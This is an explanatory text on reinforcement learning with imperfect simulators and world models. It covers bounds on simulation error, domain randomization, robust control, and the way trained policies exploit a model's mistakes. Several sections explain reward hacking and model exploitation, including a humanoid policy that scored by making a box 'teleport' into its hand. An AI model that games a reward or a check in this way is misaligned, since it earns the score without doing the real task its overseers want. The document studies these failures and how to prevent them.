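$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\Big[\sum_{s'} P(s')V(s') - \sum_{s'} \hat P(s')\hat V(s')\Big]$$

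Here $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and simulated chances of each next state under the policy. Adding and subtracting $\sum \hat P(s')V(s')$ splits the difference into two parts:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'} \big(P(s')-\hat P(s')\big)V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'} \hat P(s')\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)$$

The sum on the left is the cost of going to the wrong states on this step. At worst, the simulator moves a probability of $\varepsilon$ from the most valuable state to the least valuable one, which changes the result by at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The sum on the right is the value error from the next step onwards. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state, that sum contributes at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore

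$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is $0.00099/0.0001 = 9.9$, and the highest possible value is 100. An error of one in a thousand per step can therefore change a policy's value by almost a tenth of that maximum. The effective horizon of 100 steps is squared in the limit because an error can occur at every step and each one can affect everything that follows.

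The loss from picking the wrong policy can be twice the simulator's error on a single policy. The simulator may overestimate the value of its top-ranked policy by 9.9 and underestimate the value of the best policy by 9.9, so the chosen policy could be worse than the best one by up to 19.8.

For most systems, the lemma's limit is far too high. With the patient's numbers, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the limit is 27 on a scale that only goes up to 10, while the actual sim-to-real gap was 0.70. The gap was small because the simulator was wrong only about unstable patients, and a patient who failed to recover one day could recover the next. The limit is high because it has to cover the worst case, in which the simulator is wrong in every state and each error has the largest possible effect on the return, and that effect is permanent.

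Part of the slack comes from the proof itself. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, call the original bound "quite loose" and prove a version that nobody can improve without further assumptions. The idea is easiest to see by running reality and the simulator side by side. At each step the two distributions share at least $1-\varepsilon$ of their probability, so one can match the random draws to keep the runs together with at least that probability. After $t$ steps, they are still together with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The expected rewards at that step can then differ by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and adding up the discounted differences gives

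$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

The original proof keeps charging for new errors in runs that have already separated, which is why it can exceed the highest possible value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two limits are:

| Error per step, $\varepsilon$ | Original limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

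A simple machine reaches the tight limit exactly. In reality it earns 1 per step forever, but in the simulator it has a chance $\varepsilon$ of breaking down permanently at each step. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, its value is 100 in reality and 91.0 in the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight limit to derive a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of model exploitation cannot occur.

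The improvement matters little when $\varepsilon$ is very small, and neither version works well for a deterministic robot. If the simulator puts the robot at 1.000 metres and it really lands at 1.001, the two distributions do not overlap, so the total variation is 1 and the limit is 99 out of 100. Measuring the error in millimetres makes more sense for such systems, provided that small differences in position make small differences in value. That is usually true on open ground, but not when a millimetre determines whether a gripper touches an object or misses it.

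### Fitting the simulator to recordings

*System identification* chooses the simulator's parameters, written $\theta$, so that it reproduces real recordings as closely as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \left\| s_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2$$

For the crate, an engineer would record some pushes, simulate them with a first guess at mass and friction, adjust both until the simulated paths match the recorded ones, and test the result on pushes not used in the fitting. The same procedure can estimate delays and other properties of the control system.

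A simulator can make wrong predictions even if its equations are correct, because different parameter values can fit the same data. A crate of mass $m$ with friction coefficient $\mu$ accelerates at $F/m - \mu g$ when a robot pushes it with force $F$. Suppose every recorded push used 20 newtons, the crate accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, and $g$ is 10. A mass of 4 kg with friction of 0.3 fits the data, since $20/4 - 3 = 2$. So does a mass of 5 kg with friction of 0.2, since $20/5 - 2 = 2$. But at 40 newtons, the predicted accelerations are 7 and 6. More pushes at 20 newtons would not distinguish these two pairs of values, but a single push at 40 would. Aljalbout and colleagues use the same ambiguity between mass and friction to explain why several settings of a simulator can generate identical paths. Industrial logs are especially prone to this ambiguity because they cover so few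 operating settings.

One response is to keep every combination of parameters that fits the recordings. *Simulation-based inference* starts with a range of plausible values and uses the recordings to estimate how probable each combination is. For the crate, the probable combinations of mass and friction would lie along a line, and a policy could train on samples from that line.

A worse failure occurs when the equations are wrong. If the crate is really a barrel of water that sloshes as it moves, the fit will still return a mass and a friction coefficient. These values may predict pushes like the recorded ones fairly well, then fail when the robot stops suddenly. The best overall fit may also not be the most useful one. Aljalbout and colleagues describe research in which models that were most accurate near high-reward behaviour led to better control than models with uniform accuracy. In another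 study they cite, choosing parameters for control performance worked better than planning with the most probable ones.

### A learned motor model for ANYmal

When part of a machine is too hard to model with equations, a neural network can learn its behavior from measurements. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*. Well-known physics describes the motion of the robot's rigid limbs, but the researchers considered it nearly impossible to model accurately how control software, an electric motor, gears and a spring turn a command into a torque.

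Hwangbo and colleagues moved the real robot's legs for less than four minutes, which gave over a million samples across the 12 joints. They trained an *actuator net* to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. The robot measured the torques itself, so no one had to label the data. They then connected this network to a conventional simulation of the limbs, trained policies in the combined simulator, and ran them on the real robot. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the policy takes about 25 microseconds to choose an action on a single processor thread.

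ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record of 1.2, and also learned to get up after a fall. The speed comparison is between the whole method and earlier controllers, so it does not show how much the actuator net contributed. But the design makes sense because it uses real data only for the part that the equations modelled worst, and a few minutes of data were enough. Later work has applied the same idea to other components and to whole simulators by learning corrections from real data. A learned model is still limited by its data, and four minutes of data from healthy motors include nothing about overheated or worn ones.

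### Training in many simulators at once

*Domain randomization* accepts that the right parameters are unknown. It draws new ones for each training run and looks for the policy with the best average return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[J_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution the designer chose, and $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the policy's value in a simulator with parameters $\theta$. Besides mass and friction, the designer can vary lighting, sensor noise and delays. In a hypothetical example, a robot has ten seconds to travel as far as possible but cannot see whether the floor is wet.

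| Gait | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average, half of floors wet | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A robot trained in a simulator with only dry floors would learn the fast gait, which fails on wet floors. If half the simulated floors are wet, the medium gait has the best average distance. But in a building that is always dry, a robot using the medium gait covers 7 metres instead of 10.

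The outcome depends heavily on $p$. If fewer than about 43% of the simulated floors are wet, the robot learns the fast gait again and is no safer than before, even though it has practised on wet floors. If the range is very wide, the policy gives up speed to cope with floors that it will never meet. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that use real recordings to set the ranges, which is a form of system identification. They also say that randomization reduces the need for careful calibration, but many successful projects, including ANYmal, used both.

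Memory can reduce this loss of performance, because a robot that remembers its first few steps can notice that its feet are slipping and change its gait. It would then cover almost 10 metres on dry floors and almost 5 on wet ones. In *rapid motor adaptation*, a method that the survey describes, a separate network estimates the current conditions while the robot moves and passes the estimate to the policy. This works only if the conditions can be inferred before the robot falls.

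OpenAI's robot hand, which could solve a Rubik's cube, used both randomization and memory. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained it entirely in simulation. They used *automatic domain randomization* rather than choosing the range of each simulation parameter, such as the size of the cube, themselves. Each parameter started at a single value. The algorithm widened a parameter's range whenever the policy did well at the edge of it and narrowed the range whenever the policy did badly there, so the simulations became more varied as the policy improved. Akkaya and colleagues also saw clear signs that policies with memory adjusted to the hand during use.

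In ten real trials with a maximally difficult scramble, the best policy completed at least half of the moves six times and the whole solution twice. A standard solving program chose which faces to turn, so the trials tested the hand's dexterity rather than its ability to solve puzzles. The hand also relied on sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of its faces in these trials. The results are good evidence that a policy can transfer to a difficult physical task without real-world practice. But the 20% success rate, measured over only ten trials, would be far too low for most uses, and widening the ranges automatically did not remove the sim-to-real gap.

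### Preparing for the worst simulator

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the average with the worst case. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible transition probabilities, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi)$$

In the floor example, this leads to the slow gait, which covers 5 metres on either surface. The designer no longer has to guess how many floors are wet, only which kinds of floor exist. If the worst case can differ freely from one state and action to the next, the problem has its own Bellman equation:

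$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

For the invented patient, suppose the hospital knows only that raising an unstable patient's dose works with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. In the worst case, 0.5, the policy "hold when stable, raise when unstable" has a value of 7.03, so this is its guaranteed value. The true probability is 0.6, which gives a value of 7.40, so the guarantee holds. If the hospital had set the range at 0.7 to 0.9, the guarantee would have been 7.68, which is higher than the value real patients get.

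A very wide range makes the guarantee more likely to hold but can make the policy useless, because the safest action is often to do very little. The policy becomes even more cautious because the equation allows the worst case to change at every step. For example, a floor could be slippery whenever the robot needs grip and sticky whenever it needs to slide, although no real floor behaves this way. Excluding such combinations makes the problem much harder to solve. A practical approximation is *adversarial training*, in which a second agent learns to push the robot off balance while the robot learns to cope. This prepares the robot for the disturbances the second agent can produce.

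All of these methods depend on a list of things that might differ between the simulator and reality. Suppose the building also has thick carpet, on which the slow gait drags its feet and covers only 1 metre. The simulator has no carpet, so system identification will model it as an unusual hard floor. Domain randomization will train the policy on floors that are more or less wet, and the robust policy's guarantee of 5 metres will no longer hold. Varying the known parameters can sometimes compensate. A policy trained with weak motors may cope with a low battery, because the effect is similar. But it is hard to know in advance which missing mechanisms resemble something in the simulator.

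For this reason, engineers also try to make the simulator's errors matter less. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend moving the robot slowly at first, since delays and poor contact models do less harm at low speed. Penalizing abrupt changes in the action has a similar effect, as does using fast low-level controllers that correct the motion many times between the policy's decisions. These measures reduce performance somewhat, but engineers can use them without knowing which mechanism the simulator is missing.

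### A calibrated simulator that still misled

Careful calibration was not enough in a recent industrial case. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, two units that burn gas to make both heat and electricity, and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. Every three minutes, the policy chose one of three settings for each of the four devices. The fixed rules that had previously controlled the plant took over whenever the temperature in a buffer tank left its safe range.

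The simulator modeled the physical components and the plant's control logic. Its developers calibrated it with measured data, and over a two-day test its totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. The table compares the rules with the learned policy over 90 simulated days and 3 real ones.

| Measure | Simulated, rules | Simulated, policy | Real, rules | Real, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
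| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. In the real plant, it cost about 4% more than the rule-based controller it replaced and missed the target temperature by three times as much, though its emissions were slightly lower.

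One warning was that several calibrated parameters had ended up at the edges of their allowed ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of unresolved model or measurement errors. The test of total energy use was also weak, because overestimates at one hour can cancel underestimates at another. The policy did badly at keeping the water hot enough at any given moment, which total energy use does not measure.

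The simulator predicted an efficiency of 72.1% for the policy, close to the real 72.4%, but it predicted 69.7% for the old rules, which actually reached 74.7%. Some of that difference may come from comparing 90 days with 3, but it shows that a simulator can make the wrong controller look better by underestimating the existing one. Running only the new policy on the real plant would not have revealed this error.

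Some of the policy's faults also appeared in simulation, so differences between the simulator and the plant do not explain them all. In both settings, the policy kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never turned on the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing forecasts, the reward weights and a discount factor that gave too little weight to later savings. Each tank also has only three temperature sensors, so the policy had no exact measure of the stored heat. The real-world comparison covers only a few days at one plant, and the two controllers started from different temperatures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The team plans to try offline reinforcement learning on the plant's own records to depend less on the simulator.

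### Records that contain the wrong action

Real records avoid the simulator's errors, but the actions they list can also differ from what was done. A nurse may chart a drug late, or a doctor may order one that the patient never receives. In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) study records in which the true action is hidden and the recorded one is a noisy proxy for it.

Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 80%, and half of the patients receive it at random. The records list 20% of the treated patients as untreated and 20% of the untreated patients as treated. Of the patients recorded as treated, only 80% really were, so their recovery rate is $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.4 = 0.72$. For those recorded as untreated, it is 0.48. The drug therefore appears to raise recovery by 24 percentage points instead of 40, and collecting more records of the same kind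 will not correct the error. An engineer who calibrated a simulator with these records would build the same error into it.

Bian and colleagues use the patient's next state as a second clue to what really happened. Say the drug also raises the chance of normal blood pressure the next day by 50 points. If the recorded action $\tilde A$, the recovery $R$ and the next state $S'$ are related only through the true action, their covariances reveal how reliable the entries are:

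$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde A,R)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde A,S')}{\mathrm{Cov}(R,S')} = \frac{0.06\times0.075}{0.05} = 0.09$$

With half of the patients treated, this ratio equals $0.25(1-2\tau)^2$, where $\tau$ is the share of wrong entries. Solving for $\tau$ gives 0.2, even though nobody observed the true actions. Dividing the apparent effect of 24 points by $1-2\tau = 0.6$ gives the true effect of 40 points.

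The LURE estimator extends this idea to sequences of decisions. It alternates between estimating the probability that each patient actually received the treatment and using those probabilities to update its models of rewards, transitions and recording errors. The theory requires the entries to be more accurate than random guesses and the true action to affect both the reward and the next state. Like doubly robust estimators, LURE tolerates errors in some of its models if certain others are right.

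In three simulated problems with 5 to 30% of the entries wrong, LURE's estimates stayed close to the true value, and its 95% intervals contained that value in 91 to 98% of runs. Five standard methods that treated the recorded action as correct were biased. Their bias grew with the error rate in two of the problems but stayed about the same in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole.

Bian and colleagues then applied LURE to 500 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, each with 20 decisions about whether to give intravenous fluid. The outcome was the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, so lower is better. The values are discounted totals, and 62 corresponds to an average score of about 6.2 per decision.

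| Policy | Standard doubly robust estimate | LURE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
| Give fluid if SOFA is at least 3 | 66.9 (64.3 to 69.6) | 65.9 (64.3 to 67.5) |
| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

The standard method finds no clear difference between the policies, while LURE clearly favours always giving fluid. This would be expected if recording errors had hidden a real effect, but nobody can check the correction because nobody knows which entries in MIMIC-III are wrong. The independence assumption is also doubtful here. Doctors calculate the SOFA score from measurements such as blood pressure and blood tests, and the patient's state includes similar measurements. The reward and the next state may therefore be related for reasons other than the treatment, and LURE could wrongly treat that relationship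 as information about the hidden action. LURE also does not correct for hidden confounding, which could bias both columns.

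## When optimization finds the simulator's mistakes

In simulation, the Darmstadt heating policy cost 18% less than the rules it replaced, but in the real plant it cost more. Such failures would be common even if simulators were right on average. Training keeps the policy with the highest simulated score, and a score can be high because the policy is good or because the simulator overestimates it.

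Suppose a hundred policies are each truly worth 50, and the simulator's score for each one is off by an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Each score is unbiased, but the largest of a hundred such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the policy that appears best scores about 62.5 and is still worth 50 in the real environment. A longer search makes the prediction worse, since the best of 10,000 such policies would score about 69. Running the winner again in the same simulator would not help, because the same error would recur. A second simulator with unrelated errors would score the winner at about 50.

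Selection can still help if some policies are better than others. If the true values also vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the selected policy has an average score of about 67.7 and an average true value of about 58.9. Its true value is on average about 8.9 higher than that of a policy picked at random, and about 8.9 lower than its score predicted.

*Simulation optimization bias* is the name for this effect in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which analyses it for domain randomization. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average value over the designer's whole range of simulators, and $\hat J_n(\pi)$ its average over the $n$ simulators drawn for training. Then

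$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_n(\pi)\big] = \max_\pi J(\pi)$$

On average, the policy that scores best in training gets a score at least as high as the best value any policy could achieve over the full range of simulator settings, even if the errors in the simulators' parameters are unbiased. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) points out that a learner trained in one accurate simulator may perform better because it can concentrate on a single setting, but the optimistic bias in its training score makes its policy less likely to transfer.

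Real training compares far more than a hundred policies, and their errors are not independent. Similar policies benefit from the same mistake, so once a policy benefits slightly from an error, small adjustments can increase the benefit. This is why a simulator's average accuracy can be misleading. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, observe that a model can be 99% accurate and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. In a maze, for example, the real route to the goal might take seven steps, while a faulty model lets the agent pass through a wall and arrive in three. An agent that moves at random seldom reaches that wall, so the error hardly affects the average, but a trained agent goes through the wall in every episode.

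### Ranking policies in the wrong order

A simulator can overestimate a policy without leading anyone to a worse choice. The simulator in the dosing example overrated the new policy but still correctly ranked it above the old routine. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by the order of policies rather than by the size of the error. Two sets of transition probabilities, $P$ and $\hat P$, are *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

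$$J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat P}(\pi') > J_{\hat P}(\pi)$$

If the few days of real data are representative, the heating plant is an example of a reversed ranking, because the simulator rated the learned policy above the old rules but the policy performed worse in the real plant. The hundred equal policies are not an example, because they have no true ranking to reverse. In the version where the true values vary, the simulator puts a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order.

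The theorems exclude simulators that are *trivial*, meaning they give every policy the same value, or *equivalent* to reality, meaning they rank all policies in the same order as reality does. The question is whether any other simulator can avoid exploitation.

Suppose policies may depend on the time step as well as the state, and the simulator scores some policies higher than others. If it gives equal scores to two policies when one is better in reality, it must also rank some other pair in the wrong order. A policy that chooses at random between two others at the start has the weighted average of their values, both in the simulator and in reality. Mixing a little of a high-scoring policy into the worse of the tied pair, and a little of a low-scoring policy into the better, therefore makes the simulator score the worse one higher. If the amounts are small enough, the better one remains better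 in reality.

Policies that depend only on the state are harder to analyse, so the proof considers small changes to them instead. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, $p$ and $q$. Raising $p$ by 0.01 adds 1 to the policy's value both in reality and in the simulator. Raising $q$ by 0.01 adds 1 in reality but only 0.5 in the simulator. Raising either one alone therefore improves the policy in both. But lowering $p$ by 0.03 and raising $q$ by 0.04 changes the real value by $-3 + 4 = +1$ and the simulated value by $-3 + 2 = -1$. Training in the simulator would push the policy in the opposite direction, which lowers its real value.

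A change like this exists unless the direction of improvement is the same in both models at every policy. The paper proves that in that case, the two models rank all policies identically. The result applies to any policy set that contains an *open* subset, meaning that the set contains some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Examples include the set of all stationary policies, the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Excluding bad or highly random policies therefore does not rule out misranking.

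A designer might instead consider only a short list of policies. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that a finite list always allows a reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but never reverses a preference. (The new paper adds a missing condition to that theorem.) The guarantee does not extend to transition models. In a counterexample with two states and three policies, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one earns something in between, whatever the transition probabilities are. Every model therefore gives the same ranking, so none can differ from the true one as the guarantee requires. The example shows that a finite list is not enough for the guarantee, but it does not show that short lists are dangerous, because exploitation is impossible in it. The conditions under which finite lists would have such a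 guarantee remain an open question.

In *reward hacking*, the reward is wrong rather than the simulator, and an agent does well on the stand-in reward but badly on the intended one. Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. Even with the true transition probabilities, the worse policy can score higher under a false reward for the states and actions it visits more often than the better policy does. But some reward hacking has no counterpart in model exploitation. If the true reward is given for one action and the false reward for another, regardless of the state, an agent can hack the false reward. Errors in the transition probabilities could not cause the same mistake, because they change only which states the agent reaches, and the state doesn't affect the reward.

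### A horizon short enough to be safe

Since small misrankings may not matter, the paper also defines a tolerance. Two models are $\eta$-exploitable if each prefers a different policy of some pair by more than $\eta$. For that to happen, the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\eta$, so at least one of them must exceed $\eta$. The tight version of the simulation lemma limits the error on any policy, and that limit grows with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. Setting it equal to $\eta$ gives the longest horizon that is certainly safe:

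$$H = \frac{(1+\eta) + \sqrt{(1-\eta)^2 + 4\eta/\varepsilon}}{2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is again the largest total variation between the real and simulated next states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a tolerance of $\eta = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 extends it to about 33, so a model ten times as accurate allows planning only about three times as far ahead. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\eta/\varepsilon}$, which is 10 steps when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

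None of this determines how much a user would lose. The paper compares pairs of three-state models with a horizon of 10 steps. One pair had an error of 0.81 per step, but its worst misranking was only 0.66. Another had a smaller error of 0.64 per step, but its worst misranking was 4.35. The theorem's limits for the two pairs were 8.79 and 8.52, so they gave almost no indication of which pair had the worse misranking.

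The theorems also do not show that training will reach a misranked pair of policies, or that the simulator's top policy is bad. A simulator could misrank mediocre policies and still rank the best one first. Misranking good policies can also matter little. If every policy under consideration is within 0.1 of the best in reality, choosing the wrong one lowers performance by at most 0.1. But training favors policies that are nearly the best in the simulator, and these may be far from the best in reality. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, which excludes most robots. Finding out how often optimization leads to bad policies in practice requires studying trained systems.

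### The box that teleported

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, saw this happen with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The task was to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They used a *world model* instead of a hand-built simulator. This is a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will show after each command, and they trained it on 16.5 hours of varied movement that they recorded on the real robot. Another network estimated from the images whether the robot was doing the task. They trained the policy only inside the world model.

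The policy learned to score without grasping anything. In one predicted sequence, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

Amigo and colleagues then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and fine-tuned the world model on the old and new data together. They did this seven times, collecting 4.4 more hours of data. In the sequences they show from the fine-tuned model, neither trick works anymore. They had also looked for weak spots by having a person in a virtual-reality headset move the simulated robot.

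On the real robot, the final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 trials. A policy trained by imitation succeeded in 7, and ten trials are too few to tell which is better. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in only 1 despite training in the same world model, so a patched model does not guarantee a good policy. The comparison also leaves out the successful method before patching, so we don't know how much the patching helped.

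### Imagined successes in robot training

Developers now use world models to improve *vision-language-action* policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They first train the policy by imitation, then let it practise in video that the world model predicts. Prediction errors build up as the video continues, and objects may move in ways the robot's actions could not have caused. *WoVR* (2026) identifies these errors, called hallucinations, as a central obstacle to this kind of training, because the policy can be rewarded for actions that succeed in the video but would fail on a real robot.

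Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to give each eight-frame piece of predicted video a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. To create the training labels, they had the world model predict the results of recorded actions and compared the predictions with the real video, using measures of appearance, depth, motion and image quality. During practice, the score reduces the reward:

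$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, an apparent success with a score of 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1, and with $\alpha = 1$ it earns only 0.2. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others in its group and rescales the differences. If every attempt in a group hallucinates equally, the reduction cancels out.

They tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, starting with a policy trained on one expert demonstration per task. WMPO, an earlier method, trains the policy in a video model without a hallucination score. The version of WoVR here does not update the world model during training. The figures are success rates in per cent.

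| Task group | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR, fixed world model | HaWMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Object | 36.3 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Mean | 48.7 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

Practice in an imperfect model helped even without a hallucination score, since WMPO achieved more than half of the total gain. The lead over WoVR is small, and Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each group of tasks using success rates in LIBERO, a selection that favours high scores. On a real G1 robot, successes over two tasks rose from 27 to 32 out of 40, while WoVR reached 29. The gain of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 10 points, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

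### Remedies that need no new trials

Shortening the predicted sequences leaves less time for errors to build up. If 1% of predicted steps contain a serious error, a 100-step sequence has a 63% chance of including at least one, while a 10-step sequence has a 10% chance. *WoVR* starts some sequences from recorded situations close to the critical moments of a task, so the policy can practise those moments without a long prediction first. *WoVR+* (2026) keeps this technique and extends the system to several camera views and longer tasks.

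The method requires recordings of the critical moments. Because each sequence is short, it leaves out later rewards, which have to be estimated separately. Without that estimate, the policy becomes short-sighted, which was also one of the heating policy's faults. The WoVR experiments support the approach, but there is no proven limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best policy in the real environment.

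Uncertainty penalties, such as MOPO's, lower the reward for uncertain predictions without changing the length of the predicted sequence. MOReL (2020) ends the sequence when uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO (2021) doesn't measure uncertainty, but lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. HaWMPO's hallucination score has a similar purpose but is learned from past prediction errors.

Since these penalties miss confident errors, it matters how well a model's uncertainty tracks its mistakes. Amigo and colleagues compared how much a model's repeated predictions differed from each other with how far they were from the truth. The ratio of spread to error was 0.67 for their large world model and 0.28 for a lightweight one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". Policies trained with the lightweight model alone failed every real trial on all three tasks. The study did not test a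 penalty, but one based on the lightweight model's spread would have been too small.

Penalties also keep the policy away from uncertain regions without making the model any better there. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to repair the model with human judgement instead. Most people cannot demonstrate how to control a robot, but they can see that a box should not teleport. In their method, a person compares two transitions and picks the more realistic one. The world model's own probabilities serve as its prediction of that choice:

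$$\Pr(\text{person picks } x \text{ over } y) = \frac{\hat P(x)}{\hat P(x) + \hat P(y)}$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.3 to stopping at it. It then predicts that a person choosing between the two will pick stopping only a third of the time. When the person picks stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through. The person must be asked which attempt is more realistic, because if asked which was better at the task, they might prefer the one that went through the wall.

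Labels are an inefficient way to teach a model from scratch, since it took about a million of them to match or beat what the model learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing a mostly correct model takes far fewer, especially if the questions focus on transitions where several copies of the model disagree. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions started from random states. On the puzzle game Sokoban, the targeted questions improved the model, while questions from random states made it worse.

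In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions, rather than people, supplied error-free labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the model's errors, not the success of policies trained in it. The method targets obvious violations, so it would not help with a friction coefficient that is 10% too low. Its choice of questions can also miss errors on which all the copies agree.

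### Letting the policy find the errors

Patching does not require an estimate of which states the model gets wrong, because the exploiting policy visits them anyway. But each round corrects only the errors that the latest policy exploited, and the new policy may exploit others, which is presumably why the humanoid needed seven rounds. Patching also requires running a known faulty policy on the real system. This does little damage when a humanoid closes its hand on empty air, but it would be unacceptable with drug doses.

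Dann and colleagues turn the search for errors into the goal of training the simulator. Their *policy-aware* objective is to find the simulator $\hat P$ whose largest error on any policy is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\hat P}\,\max_\pi\, \big|J_P(\pi) - J_{\hat P}(\pi)\big|$$

Checking every policy is impossible, so one method trains a second agent in the real environment, with the simulator's prediction error at each step as its reward. The agent learns to go where errors accumulate, and the transitions it records there are used to train the next version of the simulator. The largest error on any policy's value is provably at most $\gamma L E$, where $E$ is the highest total error that such an agent could collect and $L$ limits how quickly a policy's value can change between nearby states. A small $E$ therefore means that a policy can gain little by exploiting the simulator's errors.

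They illustrate this with an agent that can only cross a room through a narrow gap, where a strong wind pushes it downwards. Random movement produces little data there, so the first simulator gets the wind wrong. The error-seeking steps concentrate in the gap, and the later simulator predicts the wind correctly.

In five simulated control tasks, the initial data under-represented sensitive situations such as ground contact and joint limits. The policy-aware simulator's error in those situations was lower than a conventionally trained one's by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the policy-aware simulator had a higher average error (0.076 against 0.055) but less than half the error in sensitive situations (0.081 against 0.178), so choosing by average error would have meant choosing the wrong one for this purpose. However, the conventional simulator learned only from the biased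 initial data, while the policy-aware one also received new samples from the difficult regions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra data rather than the training objective.

In a further experiment, Dann and colleagues gave both methods a million steps in the test environment. The conventional method used soft actor-critic to collect its data, so its data came mostly from situations that brought high reward. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator. Policies trained in the policy-aware simulators came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, while those trained in the conventional simulators failed on three.

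The "real" environment in these tests was another simulator, and a million steps is a lot of practice for tasks this simple. A robot could feasibly collect nearly that much data, since the humanoid's 20.9 hours contain about 750,000 steps at ten commands per second. But an agent that can practise for that long may be able to learn the task directly, and the simulator would then be useful mainly for training further policies. The error-seeking agent also has to visit the situations that the simulator predicts worst, so a hospital that has only its records cannot use the method.

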